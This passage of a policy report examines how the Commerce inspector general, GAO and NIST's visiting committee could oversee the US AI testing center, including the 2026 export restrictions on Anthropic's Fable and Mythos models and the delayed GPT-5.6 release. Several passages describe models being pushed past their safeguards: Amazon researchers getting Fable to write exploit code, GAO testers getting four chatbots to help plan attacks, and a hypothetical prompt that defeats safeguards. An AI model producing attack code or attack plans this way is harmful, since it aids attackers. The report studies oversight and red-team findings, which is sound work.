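The public record is better evidence about audits than about investigations. The office normally announces audits when they begin, and the law requires its semiannual reports to describe any audit or evaluation it closed without publishing. In the six months to March 2026 it listed two: the unreleased evaluation of the International Trade Administration and an abandoned audit of regional technology grants. The office is therefore unlikely to have finished a secret audit of the center in that period.

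The same rule covers closed, undisclosed investigations of senior employees. The office listed one, an unproven complaint of retaliation, without naming the agency. The case number suggests that the investigation began in fiscal 2023, before the institute existed. The office doesn't have to disclose open investigations, or closed ones involving only junior staff. If it began investigating the April 2026 removal of Collin Burns or the June halt on publication, that investigation could easily still be open.

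Those events fall in the period covered by the next semiannual report, for April to September 2026, which may not become public until late November.

The work plans are weaker evidence of what the office is doing. Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 plan lists the vulnerability database, though the office was reviewing it between June 2025 and April 2026. The office says in its plans to expect additional projects during the year, and it could start one on the center without changing the published plan.

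The office may also have covered the center in broader audits. Each year it reviews information security across the department, and outside accountants audit the department's finances. Either could include the center's computers or spending in a sample. The security reviews matter to developers because their unreleased models and unfixed vulnerabilities would interest hackers. In the fiscal 2024 review, the department scored 2 or 3 out of 5 in each of five areas. A developer could reasonably cite those scores when asking for limits on what the center stores. But neither kind of audit would likely show whether the center had softened a test result.

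### Why the office may have passed the center over

The inspector general has reviewed the vulnerability database, which had a smaller budget than the center, so the center's small budget is a weak explanation for the lack of a review, though it is the most obvious one. In fiscal 2023 CISA paid nearly $3.8 million toward the database, about half of its funding that year. That puts the database's total budget at around $7.6 million, less than the $10 million Congress appropriates for the center. The review of the database found only about $1 million in waste and possible savings.

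The database was a more obvious subject for review than the center because it had failed publicly. About 300,000 people or systems use it in a typical month, and anyone could see that new entries lacked the usual details. In April 2024 more than 50 cybersecurity professionals asked Congress and the commerce secretary to investigate. The center has no comparable group of users. If it dropped a test at a developer's request, perhaps only the developer and a few of the center's staff would know, and both might have reasons not to disclose it.

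The center was also difficult to audit in 2025 because it had lost its director, changed its name and mission, and faced possible closure. The inspector general's office sometimes waits for a program to stabilize before auditing it, or drops the audit. It suspended its audit of regional technology grants in February 2025 while an agency moved its data, then dropped the audit in December after learning that the next awards would not come until the spring.

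Political caution is another possible reason. An audit of the halt on publication would have to examine instructions from White House officials, and in March 2026 the inspector general's office had no Senate-confirmed head. There is no public evidence that political caution influenced the office's choices. The office had already left the center out of its fiscal 2025 plan, published a week before the change of administration.

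By the autumn of 2026, the case for an audit was stronger. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations, had agreements with five leading developers, and had stopped publishing most of its assessments of American models. The office says it reserves its discretionary audits for the programs with the highest risks or greatest effects on the department. Its fiscal 2027 plan will show more clearly than the earlier two whether it considers the center one of those programs.

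## What can GAO examine at the center, and what have its AI reviews covered?

GAO can inspect almost any record the center holds, and can sue the Commerce Department if the department refuses. It can also inspect records of the center's work at other agencies, while the inspector general can only ask those agencies for records. But GAO usually has no right to a developer's own files unless a law or an agreement grants it. As of December 4, 2026, GAO does not appear to have published a review of the center or of its agreements with developers. Most of GAO's AI reviews have covered how federal agencies use AI.

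### How a review starts

Section 717 of the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* requires the comptroller general, who heads GAO, to evaluate a government program when either house of Congress orders it or a committee with jurisdiction over the program asks. The comptroller general can also start an evaluation without a request.

Section 717 covers programs that the government carries out "under existing law". That probably includes the center, since NIST has its own statutes and runs the center as part of its work. The department could argue that the center isn't covered because it has no founding statute, but the argument would be weak. Section 712 of the U.S. Code also requires the comptroller general to investigate all matters related to the use of public money, and the center spends $10 million a year that Congress appropriates.

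Under its protocols for working with Congress, GAO gives first priority to mandates, then to requests from congressional and committee leaders, then to requests from individual members. A mandate can be a law or an instruction in a committee report, so the committees that write the center's budget could order a review in the report that accompanies their spending bill.

The protocols treat review requests from the chair and the senior minority member of a committee or subcommittee the same. Jay Obernolte, who wants to write the center into law, could request a review as chair of the House research subcommittee, and so could Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. The members of Congress who wrote to administration officials about the center in 2026 had to rely on what those officials chose to tell them, but GAO's auditors could have read the files.

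Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*. Their committee leaders can then schedule hearings on what GAO finds, but they could already have asked for a review in 2026.

GAO might also examine the center without a specific request. A 2010 law requires GAO to look for federal programs with duplicative goals and activities and to report on them every year. Under that law, GAO could check whether the center repeats cyber tests that the NSA and other agencies run.

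### From the first meeting to the final report

GAO begins a review by notifying the agency and holding an entrance conference, where the auditors explain their aims and the agency names its contacts. This meeting should take place within 14 days of the notice, but GAO (2020) told Congress that the Defense Department had trouble meeting that target in past years.

The auditors then collect documents, interview officials and compare what they find with set criteria. GAO writes the federal government's internal control standards, under which managers should document significant events and decisions. Auditors could judge the center's records of changed test findings against those standards.

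Before publishing, GAO sends the agency a draft for comment. GAO says its 2004 protocols, since replaced, allowed 7 to 30 days. The law lets GAO extend the comment period beyond 30 days only if the agency shows that more time is necessary and likely to make the report more accurate. An agency can't delay a report by failing to comment.

While the agency has the draft report, the committee or member of Congress who requested the review can ask for a copy. GAO must list in the final report any significant changes it made because of the agency's comments, and give the reasons.

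This rule covers only comments from agencies. If GAO let a developer check a draft for trade secrets, the law would not require GAO to disclose the changes it made at the company's request.

### What GAO can demand from agencies

Section 716 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, *Availability of information and inspection of records*, requires every agency to give GAO the information it needs about the agency's duties, activities, organization and finances. GAO may inspect the agency's records to get that information. At the center, those records would include developer agreements, test logs, draft reports and correspondence with companies.

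If an agency withholds a record, GAO can enforce its right in four steps:

1. The comptroller general writes to the head of the agency, citing the legal authority for the request and the reason for it.
2. The head of the agency has 20 days to respond, and must describe any record withheld and explain why.
3. If GAO still can't inspect the record, the comptroller general can report the refusal to the president, the attorney general, the director of the White House budget office, the head of the agency and Congress.
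4. Twenty days after that report, the comptroller general can sue in the federal district court in Washington. If the court orders the agency to produce the record, it can punish disobedience as contempt.

The process takes at least 40 days before GAO can sue, but it gives GAO a power the inspector general lacks, since the inspector general can't subpoena the Commerce Department.

#### Records that GAO can't sue for

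The law rules out a lawsuit in three situations:

- The record relates to activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.
- A statute specifically exempts the record from disclosure to the comptroller general.
- The president or the budget director certifies that FOIA's exemptions for internal deliberations or law enforcement could cover the record, and that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations.

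The intelligence exception could apply to the NSA's classified tests or to the center's work on Chinese models. Unless the work is designated under that exception, GAO has a right to records from the NSA as well as Commerce.

The exception for specific statutes seems unlikely to protect a developer's secrets, because neither the Trade Secrets Act nor the CRADA statute mentions the comptroller general. The certification doesn't cover trade secrets as such either, because it relies on FOIA exemptions other than the one for trade secrets.

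But a certification could cover the drafts, comments and emails that would best show whether someone had softened or delayed a report. The White House could use it to protect discussions of the June halt on publication, but the president or the budget director would have to make the certification personally and give Congress a complete explanation.

A developer has limited grounds to object that GAO's auditors would leak its secrets. GAO must keep a record as confidential as the agency that supplied it is required to, and GAO staff face the same legal penalties as agency staff for unauthorized disclosure. These confidentiality rules do not authorize anyone to withhold the information from Congress.

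### Can GAO enforce its rights against this administration?

GAO's best-known lawsuit over records began with a question much like those about the center. In 2002 Comptroller General David Walker sued Vice President Dick Cheney for the records of an energy policy task force, to learn whom it had met while writing the policy, including people from the energy industry. GAO's lawyers argued in a court brief, *Walker v. Cheney reply*, that the vice president was the head of an agency under section 716.

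The judge dismissed the case that December without deciding whether they were right. He ruled that Walker had not suffered the kind of injury that allows someone to sue, and noted that neither house of Congress nor any committee had authorized the lawsuit. GAO did not appeal.

Congress strengthened section 716 in 2017 by explicitly authorizing the comptroller general to sue for agency records and instructing judges to recognize that authority. GAO does not appear to have tested this wording in court. A court could still find that GAO lacked the injury the Constitution requires for a lawsuit, a requirement Congress can't waive. GAO would have a stronger case for the center's records if a committee with authority over NIST had formally backed the suit.

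The Cheney case also matters because of the reported plan to move three senior center officials to the White House. GAO can clearly demand records held by Commerce, which is an agency, but if only a White House office holds a record, GAO may first have to argue over whether section 716 applies.

White House offices have been able to decline GAO's requests without going to court. During GAO's review of federal AI requirements, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), officials at the White House budget office and the Office of Science and Technology Policy declined to meet the auditors. The science office sent written feedback instead, while the budget office did not respond to a request for comments on the draft.

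GAO could still complete that review because it relied mainly on published laws, orders and guidance. It could not review the center's agreements from published documents. Michael Kratsios directs the science office and is one of the officials to whom the center's staff would report under the White House plan. Section 716 lets GAO sue for records, but not to make his staff attend an interview.

The dispute extends beyond that review. At a Senate hearing in November 2026, Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, accused the budget office of refusing to cooperate with several GAO audits. FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’* described such refusals as common across the Trump administration.

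NIST was more helpful in 2025. The deputy director of its Information Technology Laboratory gave GAO an interview, and Commerce sent technical comments on the draft. That is a good sign, but the review listed NIST's legal duties without judging how well NIST performed them. An audit of the center's dealings with developers would require information that is much more sensitive.

### Why developers' own files are harder to reach

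GAO can subpoena a private company only for records it already has a right to see "by law or by agreement". The inspector general has broader power and can subpoena any company for documents the office needs for its work.

GAO's right to see a company's records often comes from a contract. Procurement law generally lets GAO examine a contractor's records that directly concern a negotiated federal contract, and grants carry similar conditions. If the center paid a company to build a test, GAO could normally see the company's records of that work.

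The center's agreements with developers are unfunded, as far as the public record shows, so procurement law wouldn't give GAO access to the developers' records. An agreement could include a clause granting that access, but NIST's public summaries don't mention one. Even if an agreement were a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the CRADA statute wouldn't require the developer to open its records to GAO.

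Some developers sell products to other federal agencies. Microsoft, for example, has many government contracts, and GAO may be able to examine the company's records of those sales. But an email about whether to give the center an unreleased model would probably be unrelated to those sales.

GAO could read the center's files, but it would need help from the developer or the inspector general when the evidence was in a company's internal messages or a private job discussion.

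Congress has given GAO wider access to private companies before. A 2020 pandemic law let GAO inspect the records of private recipients of federal aid, interview their staff and visit their facilities. An older energy law lets GAO subpoena witnesses and documents and require written answers, according to the U.S. Code's *Powers and duties of Comptroller General*. GAO can also issue subpoenas under the Social Security Act, and courts can enforce them, according to the Social Security Administration's *Issuance of Subpoenas by Comptroller General*.

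Similar access to AI developers would let GAO compare both sides' accounts of a disputed test. But it could discourage developers from volunteering their models, since a company could avoid the audits by leaving the program. That risk would be smaller if GAO had access only to a developer's communications with the center, rather than to all of the developer's safety records.

### Who leads GAO?

Gene Dodaro, the last Senate-confirmed comptroller general, finished his 15-year term on December 29, 2025. He left amid a clash with the White House, according to Roll Call's *GAO chief’s pending exit tees up battle for a successor* (2025). His chief operating officer, Orice Williams Brown, became acting comptroller general the next day. She has all the powers of a Senate-confirmed comptroller general, according to GAO's *Comptroller General*, so the vacancy doesn't prevent GAO from demanding records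 or suing for them.

Much of the clash concerned money that Congress had approved and the administration had not spent. GAO repeatedly found that the White House budget office had broken the law by withholding funds. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget by about half, but Congress did not adopt the cut. GAO now has a budget of more than $900 million and nearly 3,000 employees, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV, *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*. Its staff is about 17 times the number of positions in the Commerce inspector general's office, though GAO covers the whole government.

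President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, the budget office's deputy director for management, to succeed Dodaro. Ueland's boss, Russell Vought, once said that GAO "shouldn't exist". The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee advanced the nomination 8 to 7 on December 1, 2026, with every Democrat opposed. The full Senate had not yet voted. *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026) reported that Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, was keeping Ueland out of a group vote on nominees.

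The dispute is partly about how the White House chose him. A 1980 law created a commission of ten members of Congress to recommend at least three candidates to the president. According to Peters, the commission never met. Senator James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican who supports Ueland, thought the White House had complied with the law's wording but was less sure it had followed the law's intent.

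Ueland told senators he would be nonpartisan. His critics included 540 former GAO employees, who warned in a letter that people could easily dismiss GAO's evidence if they saw its leader as partisan. The committee's chair, Rand Paul, replied to complaints about the process by pointing to waste and fraud, which he said had worsened during Dodaro's time because Congress failed to act on GAO's recommendations.

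Ueland's confirmation would matter most to the center if officials resisted a review. As comptroller general, he would decide whether to start a review on GAO's own initiative, formally demand records, or sue. An audit of the halt on publication might require him to challenge officials he had recently worked with. He would still have to carry out any evaluation that a committee with jurisdiction requested, but he would have considerable influence over its staffing and timing.

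The comptroller general has stronger job protection than an inspector general, because only Congress can remove the comptroller general. This would protect Ueland if he challenged the White House, but it would also make him hard to replace if he didn't, since his term would run until about the end of 2041.

### What GAO found about agencies' use of AI

In December 2023, when the AI Safety Institute was a few weeks old, GAO published *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a review of AI at 23 civilian federal agencies. GAO examined each agency's inventory of AI uses and checked whether the agencies had met requirements in a law, executive orders and White House guidance.

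Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, about 200 of them in operation. Commerce and NASA reported the most. Only five of the 20 agencies gave complete information about every use they listed, and two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

Ten of the 23 agencies had met all the AI requirements that applied specifically to them. Another 12 had met some, and one was exempt. Commerce had also completed a plan for developing AI technical standards, which was a government-wide task. But GAO found gaps in the department's inventory of its own AI. It also told Commerce to plan how to make its AI systems comply with a 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI, or to retire those that didn't.

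These findings are out of date because the inventories covered the government's AI in fiscal 2022, before agencies began to use chatbots widely, and the White House has since replaced much of its guidance.

#### What became of the recommendations

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Under section 720 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, the head of an agency that receives a recommendation has 180 days to tell GAO and several congressional committees what the agency has done or plans to do. The agency must also send a statement to the appropriations committees with its first budget request after those 180 days. The agency does not have to agree with GAO. GAO publishes the status of each recommendation on its website, with the latest evidence of progress.

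By July 2025, 19 months after the report, agencies had carried out four of the 35 recommendations. Only the Office of Personnel Management, the Transportation Department and the White House budget office had completed any.

Commerce had agreed to both recommendations addressed to it. In 2024 it told GAO that it expected to finish the inventory by the end of September and the compliance plan by the end of December. In July 2025, GAO still counted neither as complete. Commerce may have made progress since then, but the delay suggests that NIST could accept a recommendation about the center and leave it unfinished for a long time.

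A recommendation that GAO marks as complete can also lose its effect. In July 2024, GAO closed one of its recommendations to the budget office because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had satisfied it. President Trump rescinded the order six months later. If GAO persuaded the center to adopt a written rule on publishing test results, Congress would need to check later whether the rule was still in force.

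### The 2025 count of AI requirements

GAO started its 2025 review of AI duties across the government on its own authority. From November 2024 to September 2025, the auditors reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three White House guidance documents, and identified 94 current requirements that applied to the whole government or had effects across it.

GAO also described ten executive-branch groups that advise on or oversee federal AI work, but the center is not one of them. The ten include the White House science office, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and the National AI Advisory Committee, whose members the commerce secretary appoints.

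GAO's list omits the center, which makes sense given what GAO was looking for, since the center has no founding law and does not supervise other agencies' AI. But a reader who used the list as a guide to federal AI oversight would miss the office that tests frontier models before their release.

The report does cover other AI work at NIST. Laws require NIST to support technical standards for trustworthy AI and to maintain a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST must consult companies and other outsiders on this work, and the framework must not require the use of particular products. GAO listed these duties but did not test whether NIST had let companies influence its guidance too much, and it made no recommendations.

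A later audit could use the same laws as criteria. One requires NIST to take part in developing AI standards through processes that are transparent and open to all interested parties. Auditors could check whether the consortium's task groups meet that requirement when they comment on drafts. The laws would be harder to apply to a private test of an unreleased model, because the duties GAO lists concern standards and guidance, not agreements for model access.

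### Checking an agency's AI is different from checking the center

Much of GAO's other AI work is also about the government's use and purchase of AI. In 2021 GAO published a framework to help managers and auditors assess the governance, data, performance and monitoring of AI in government programs. GAO has also testified to Congress about the Department of Veterans Affairs' use of AI and the practices the department should follow.

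GAO has separately reviewed how agencies buy AI. Uncertainty about cost was one problem, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. Army officials told GAO that some proposed license fees for AI in a new combat vehicle were about $300,000 per vehicle per year.

Under White House guidance from April 2025, agencies must also test "high-impact" AI systems before deploying them. If a supplier doesn't give an agency access to the model or its code, the agency can send queries to the system and study the answers. The center often tests models in a similar way, but for a different purpose. A benefits agency needs to know whether a system handles its cases correctly, while the center may need to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

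An agency buying AI can refuse the product if it dislikes a test result, but the center has no purchase to withhold and needs the developer's goodwill to test the next model. Congress would therefore learn little about whether the center was too lenient from an audit that found agencies were testing their purchased AI well.

GAO's AI reviews overlap with the center's work in one area, because the center has agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI for federal agencies. GAO could audit that work to check whether the center applied the same standards to every supplier and whether agencies received all its findings. The auditors could also examine how the center responded to any developers who objected to results that might cost them sales. They might not see the center's separate agreements for pre-release tests.

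### Has GAO examined the center?

As of December 4, 2026, there is no known GAO audit of the center and no known congressional request for one. GAO may have mentioned the center in a broader report, or a committee may have requested a review without announcing it. None of the AI reviews described here assessed the center's agreements, how it chooses tests, or its decisions about publishing results.

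GAO has audited NIST on other subjects, including research security. It examined how NIST guards against foreign influence on its research and recommended stronger rules on what outside researchers must disclose. Auditors could similarly examine how the center handles researchers from AI developers who have ties to a company whose model they are testing.

GAO updates its list of high-risk federal programs every two years, and the next edition, due in early 2027, could also draw attention to the center. The 2025 edition had 38 areas, including federal cybersecurity, but no separate entry for AI. The Commerce inspector general's auditors consult the list when choosing projects, so an entry on the government's testing of AI models could encourage both GAO and the inspector general to examine the center.

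## Could the three bodies have reviewed the government's 2026 decisions on model releases?

In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to delay a new series. By July 9 it had dropped its objections to all of these models. The inspector general and GAO could lawfully have reviewed the Commerce Department's part in these decisions, and the visiting committee could have asked about the center's tests, but none of them could have finished a review by then. As of early December, none is known to have begun a review or been asked for one.

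### The restriction on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Anthropic offered it to the public. Mythos has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive work.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company now needed a license before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

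Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tried, including several weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reported that more than 100 security experts and technology executives urged the government to lift the controls, arguing that Fable and Mythos were not unique in their ability to find flaws.

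Anthropic and the administration disagree about whether the government approved Fable's release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested the model and approved it, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials told Axios that Anthropic had gone ahead without explicit approval. Both accounts could be true if one office had agreed to the release and another had not. The emails between Anthropic and the government would probably settle the question. A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problems, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

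The department eased the restriction in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick found that Mythos had appropriate safeguards and let Anthropic provide it to a list of organizations (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026). In his letter lifting the controls, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases (The Indian Express, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

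On the day the controls ended, Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models, technical staff to work with government evaluators, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. This could help a small center test models properly, but it could also make the center more dependent on a company it tests. An overseer would want to see the written terms and find out who proposed them.

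### The legal basis

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security handles export controls. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a 2018 law and an export regulation. The law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the regulation covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick gave no factual basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

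Commerce had never used its export-control powers this way, and it's doubtful that they cover access to a model over the internet. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, pointed out that a user who sends Fable a prompt never receives its code or trained parameters. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in federal court on June 23.

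In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told a House hearing that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on June 26 but offered it only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had requested this limit, according to The Telegraph India's *Sol searching*. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026) reports that the national security concerns came from the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy, and that the administration was to approve customers case by case. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default. After more tests and meetings, the administration agreed to a wider release, and OpenAI launched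 the models publicly on July 9.

No order or license requirement for GPT-5.6 is publicly known. President Trump's June 2 order had only invited developers to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. An auditor reviewing the Fable decision could start from a signed letter that cites particular laws, but the GPT-5.6 request may have left no formal decision to inspect.

### What the center contributed

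Accounts of the center's role differ. Transformer called the center only "peripherally involved" and reported that it appeared to have tested Anthropic's model days before the shutdown, but that the results had little influence. Those with more influence included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders.

Kessler described a more important role for the center. He told the House that Commerce had acted on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the department handled assessments, and cited the center. In S&P Global's account, he did not say that the center had recommended the restriction.

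According to Anthropic, the center tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Jacobs also reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that the center had evaluated both. But the center doesn't appear to have published its assessment, and Anthropic had an interest in describing it favorably. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that the center ran the additional tests on GPT-5.6 before its wider release, and that OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions.

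The center therefore seems to have had little say in restricting the models but a larger part in the work that led to their release. An auditor would want to know when the center reached its favorable view of Fable's original safeguards. If it reported that view before June 12, Commerce restricted the model despite its own testers' opinion, but if it reached the view later, Commerce may have acted without waiting for them. The center could also have praised the safeguards overall while taking Amazon's discovery seriously.

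Some of this work has since moved further from the center. The White House set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate security reviews and manage access to certain advanced models. The center was not on the list of participating agencies, according to Morris's *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*.

### What each body could have reviewed

The visiting committee met on June 16 and 17, days after the letter to Anthropic, and held part of the meeting in private. Members could have asked NIST's leaders whether the center had tested Fable and what it had told Lutnick. They had no role in reviewing the letter, because the committee advises only on NIST and the export bureau is a separate part of Commerce.

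The inspector general covers both the export bureau and the center. Auditors could have compared Lutnick's letter with the center's test reports, checked whether the bureau followed the 2018 law, and asked who chose the organizations that regained access to Mythos first. They could also have subpoenaed Amazon's report and its messages to officials. They would have had less to examine on GPT-5.6, because much of the decision-making seems to have happened in the White House.

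In a February 2026 letter, House Oversight Democrats (2026) asked the Commerce inspector general to investigate whether financial conflicts of interest had influenced President Trump's approval of AI chip exports to the United Arab Emirates. It is unclear whether the inspector general opened an investigation. The office's 2026 work plan includes an audit of how Commerce oversees such exports, but auditors could complete it without examining the president's reasons for the approval.

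GAO could have followed the decisions across Commerce, the Treasury and other agencies, though it would have had more difficulty at the White House.

#### The limits at the White House

GAO's right to records applies to every "agency", which Title 31 of the U.S. Code defines as a department, agency or instrumentality of the US government. Congress created the science office and the National Cyber Director's office, so GAO has a good argument that both are agencies. Its argument is weaker for the president's personal staff, such as Wiles. The judge in the Cheney case did not decide whether the law covered the vice president.

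Even if a White House office counts as an agency, the president or the budget director could block a lawsuit over its internal deliberations by issuing a certification.

These limits affect access to the records of the people involved in 2026:

| Whose records | Commerce inspector general | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick, Kessler and the center | Can demand them | Can demand them and sue |
| Bessent at the Treasury | Can only request them | Can demand them and sue |
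| The cyber director's and science offices | Can demand only copies held by Commerce | Can probably demand them, but a certification could block a lawsuit |
| Wiles and other personal staff of the president | Can demand only copies held by Commerce | Has an uncertain right to them |

The Presidential Records Act makes a president's official records public property and sets rules for their release after the term ends, as FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* explained. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the public must generally wait another five years to request his records. A congressional committee can ask the National Archives for them sooner if it needs them for its work.

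#### Questions from Congress

On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent 12 questions directly to Lutnick in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked which technical evaluations supported the letter to Anthropic, who had prepared those evaluations, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. They requested answers by June 26.

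In August five Democratic senators asked for an explanation of what they called a "black-box" process, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. It is unclear whether either group received a full reply. One of the House members, Jay Obernolte, could also have asked GAO to review the center's role.

### A hypothetical softened report

The 2026 disputes concerned the government's power over developers, whereas capture would give developers influence over the government. The following example of capture is hypothetical, and nothing suggests that it has happened.

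A developer gives the center a model three weeks before its launch. Two testers find a prompt that defeats the safeguards and makes the model write working attack code, so their draft report calls the safeguards inadequate. An executive at the developer phones a manager at the center, warns that the report could delay the launch, and mentions that the developer is reconsidering the free computing it provides. The manager changes "inadequate" to "strong, with minor exceptions". The center sends the revised report to the developer and other agencies, and the developer releases the model on time.

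The events of June made a developer's threat to withhold its next model weaker in such a case. Kessler told the House that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. But a developer also has more to gain from getting a bad report changed, because the report could now cost it weeks of sales.

#### Who would know, and what the records would show

At first, the testers, the manager and the executive might be the only people who knew. Evaluators from other agencies would also know about the flaw if they took part in the test. The center's logs would show the attack code, and the saved drafts would show the changed wording. Phone records might show that the executive called, but not what he or she said. An investigator would need testimony or the developer's internal messages to prove the threat about computing.

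The visiting committee would probably never hear about the case. A tester who described the flaw at a public meeting might be committing a crime by disclosing the company's confidential information. If members asked how often the center changed reports at a developer's request, the manager could describe this change as a routine correction. Even if members learned the truth, they could only recommend better procedures, perhaps months later.

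The inspector general would most likely learn of the manager's change to the report from a tester's complaint. The law protects testers who complain, but only two worked on the project, so the manager could easily guess who had complained. The inspector general's office might also send the complaint back to NIST's managers. If it investigated, it could compare the drafts within weeks, interview the staff and subpoena the executive's messages. Finding out why the manager changed the report could take many months.

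The outcome would depend on the manager's motive. If the executive had offered the manager a job, prosecutors might have a case. If the manager only wanted to keep the free computing, there might be no crime, though the department could discipline the manager for abuse of authority. In either case, the inspector general could recommend that the center document every change to a finding.

Some Commerce employees already seem to distrust the department's handling of sensitive cases. According to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, investigators took stalled chip-smuggling cases to the FBI, and the officials who described this feared retribution. Lutnick's spokesman called claims that Lutnick had interfered "completely false". A tester with similar fears could also go to the FBI, but the bureau would have little to investigate without a suspected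 crime.

GAO would probably become involved through Congress. A tester could tell a committee, which could request a review. GAO could read the center's drafts and the copies sent to other agencies, but it would normally have no right to the executive's messages. Perhaps a year after the launch, GAO could report that the center had changed a finding without new evidence. It could recommend a rule against such changes, and Congress could hold a hearing or write the rule into law.

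The flaw could also become known without a whistleblower. The government learned of Amazon's discovery within three days of Fable's release. If outside researchers found the flaw in the hypothetical model, officials would have reason to ask why the center had called it minor.

### How long reviews take

For an audit of AI safeguards, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users and tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. They obtained usable information for an attack plan from each in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). But the audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), and GAO published the report on November 18. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in the meantime. GAO agreed with Anthropic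 that the tests reflected only one point in time.

GAO can work faster when it relies on interviews. It assessed generative AI between June and October 2024, interviewing eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns of privacy, transparency issues in commercial generative AI development*. Interviews might not reveal that a report had been softened, because the people who knew would have reasons to keep quiet.

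Even the quickest of these reviews took much longer than the government's decisions:

| Decision or review | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Commerce restricts Fable after its release | 3 days |
| GPT-5.6 goes from limited preview to public launch | 13 days |
| Commerce lifts its restriction on Fable | 18 days |
| Voluntary review before release under the June order | Up to 30 days |
| GAO's 2024 assessment of generative AI | About 4 months |
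| The inspector general's review of NIST's vulnerability database | About 10 months |
| GAO's audit of chatbot safeguards | About 10 months, plus a month before publication |

If an agency resisted, a review would take even longer. GAO must wait at least 40 days before it can sue for records, more than twice as long as the restriction on Fable lasted.

The inspector general's seven-day letter is the only formal step that could have been completed before these disputes ended. If the office had found a flagrant problem with the restriction on Fable, Lutnick would have had to send its report to Congress within a week, even though he had signed the restriction. But the office would have needed to discover the problem within days.

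### Can a late review still deter?

A review that comes too late for one release can still influence the next. The center tests new models from the same few developers, so managers who soften a report have to expect that auditors may read the drafts while they still work there. NIST changed how it ran its vulnerability database before the inspector general published the review. A late finding can also matter for a model still in use. Anthropic switched off Fable within hours of receiving Lutnick's letter, so a developer could do the same if auditors found a serious flaw a year after release.

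Critics can reply that by the time of a late review, attackers may have exploited the flaw or the developer may have replaced the model. If the restriction on Fable was unjustified, the review would also do little for users who lost access for more than two weeks.

Deterrence also requires officials to believe that a review is likely. The center's staff have little reason to expect one, because there are no known outside audits of the center from its first three years. The prospect of a review probably still discourages acts that leave clear records and carry legal penalties, such as trading a test result for a job. It is less likely to stop a manager from softening a sentence after a phone call. White House officials who ask a developer to delay a model have even less to fear, because auditors may never obtain records of their discussions.

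## Which proposals would change oversight of the center?

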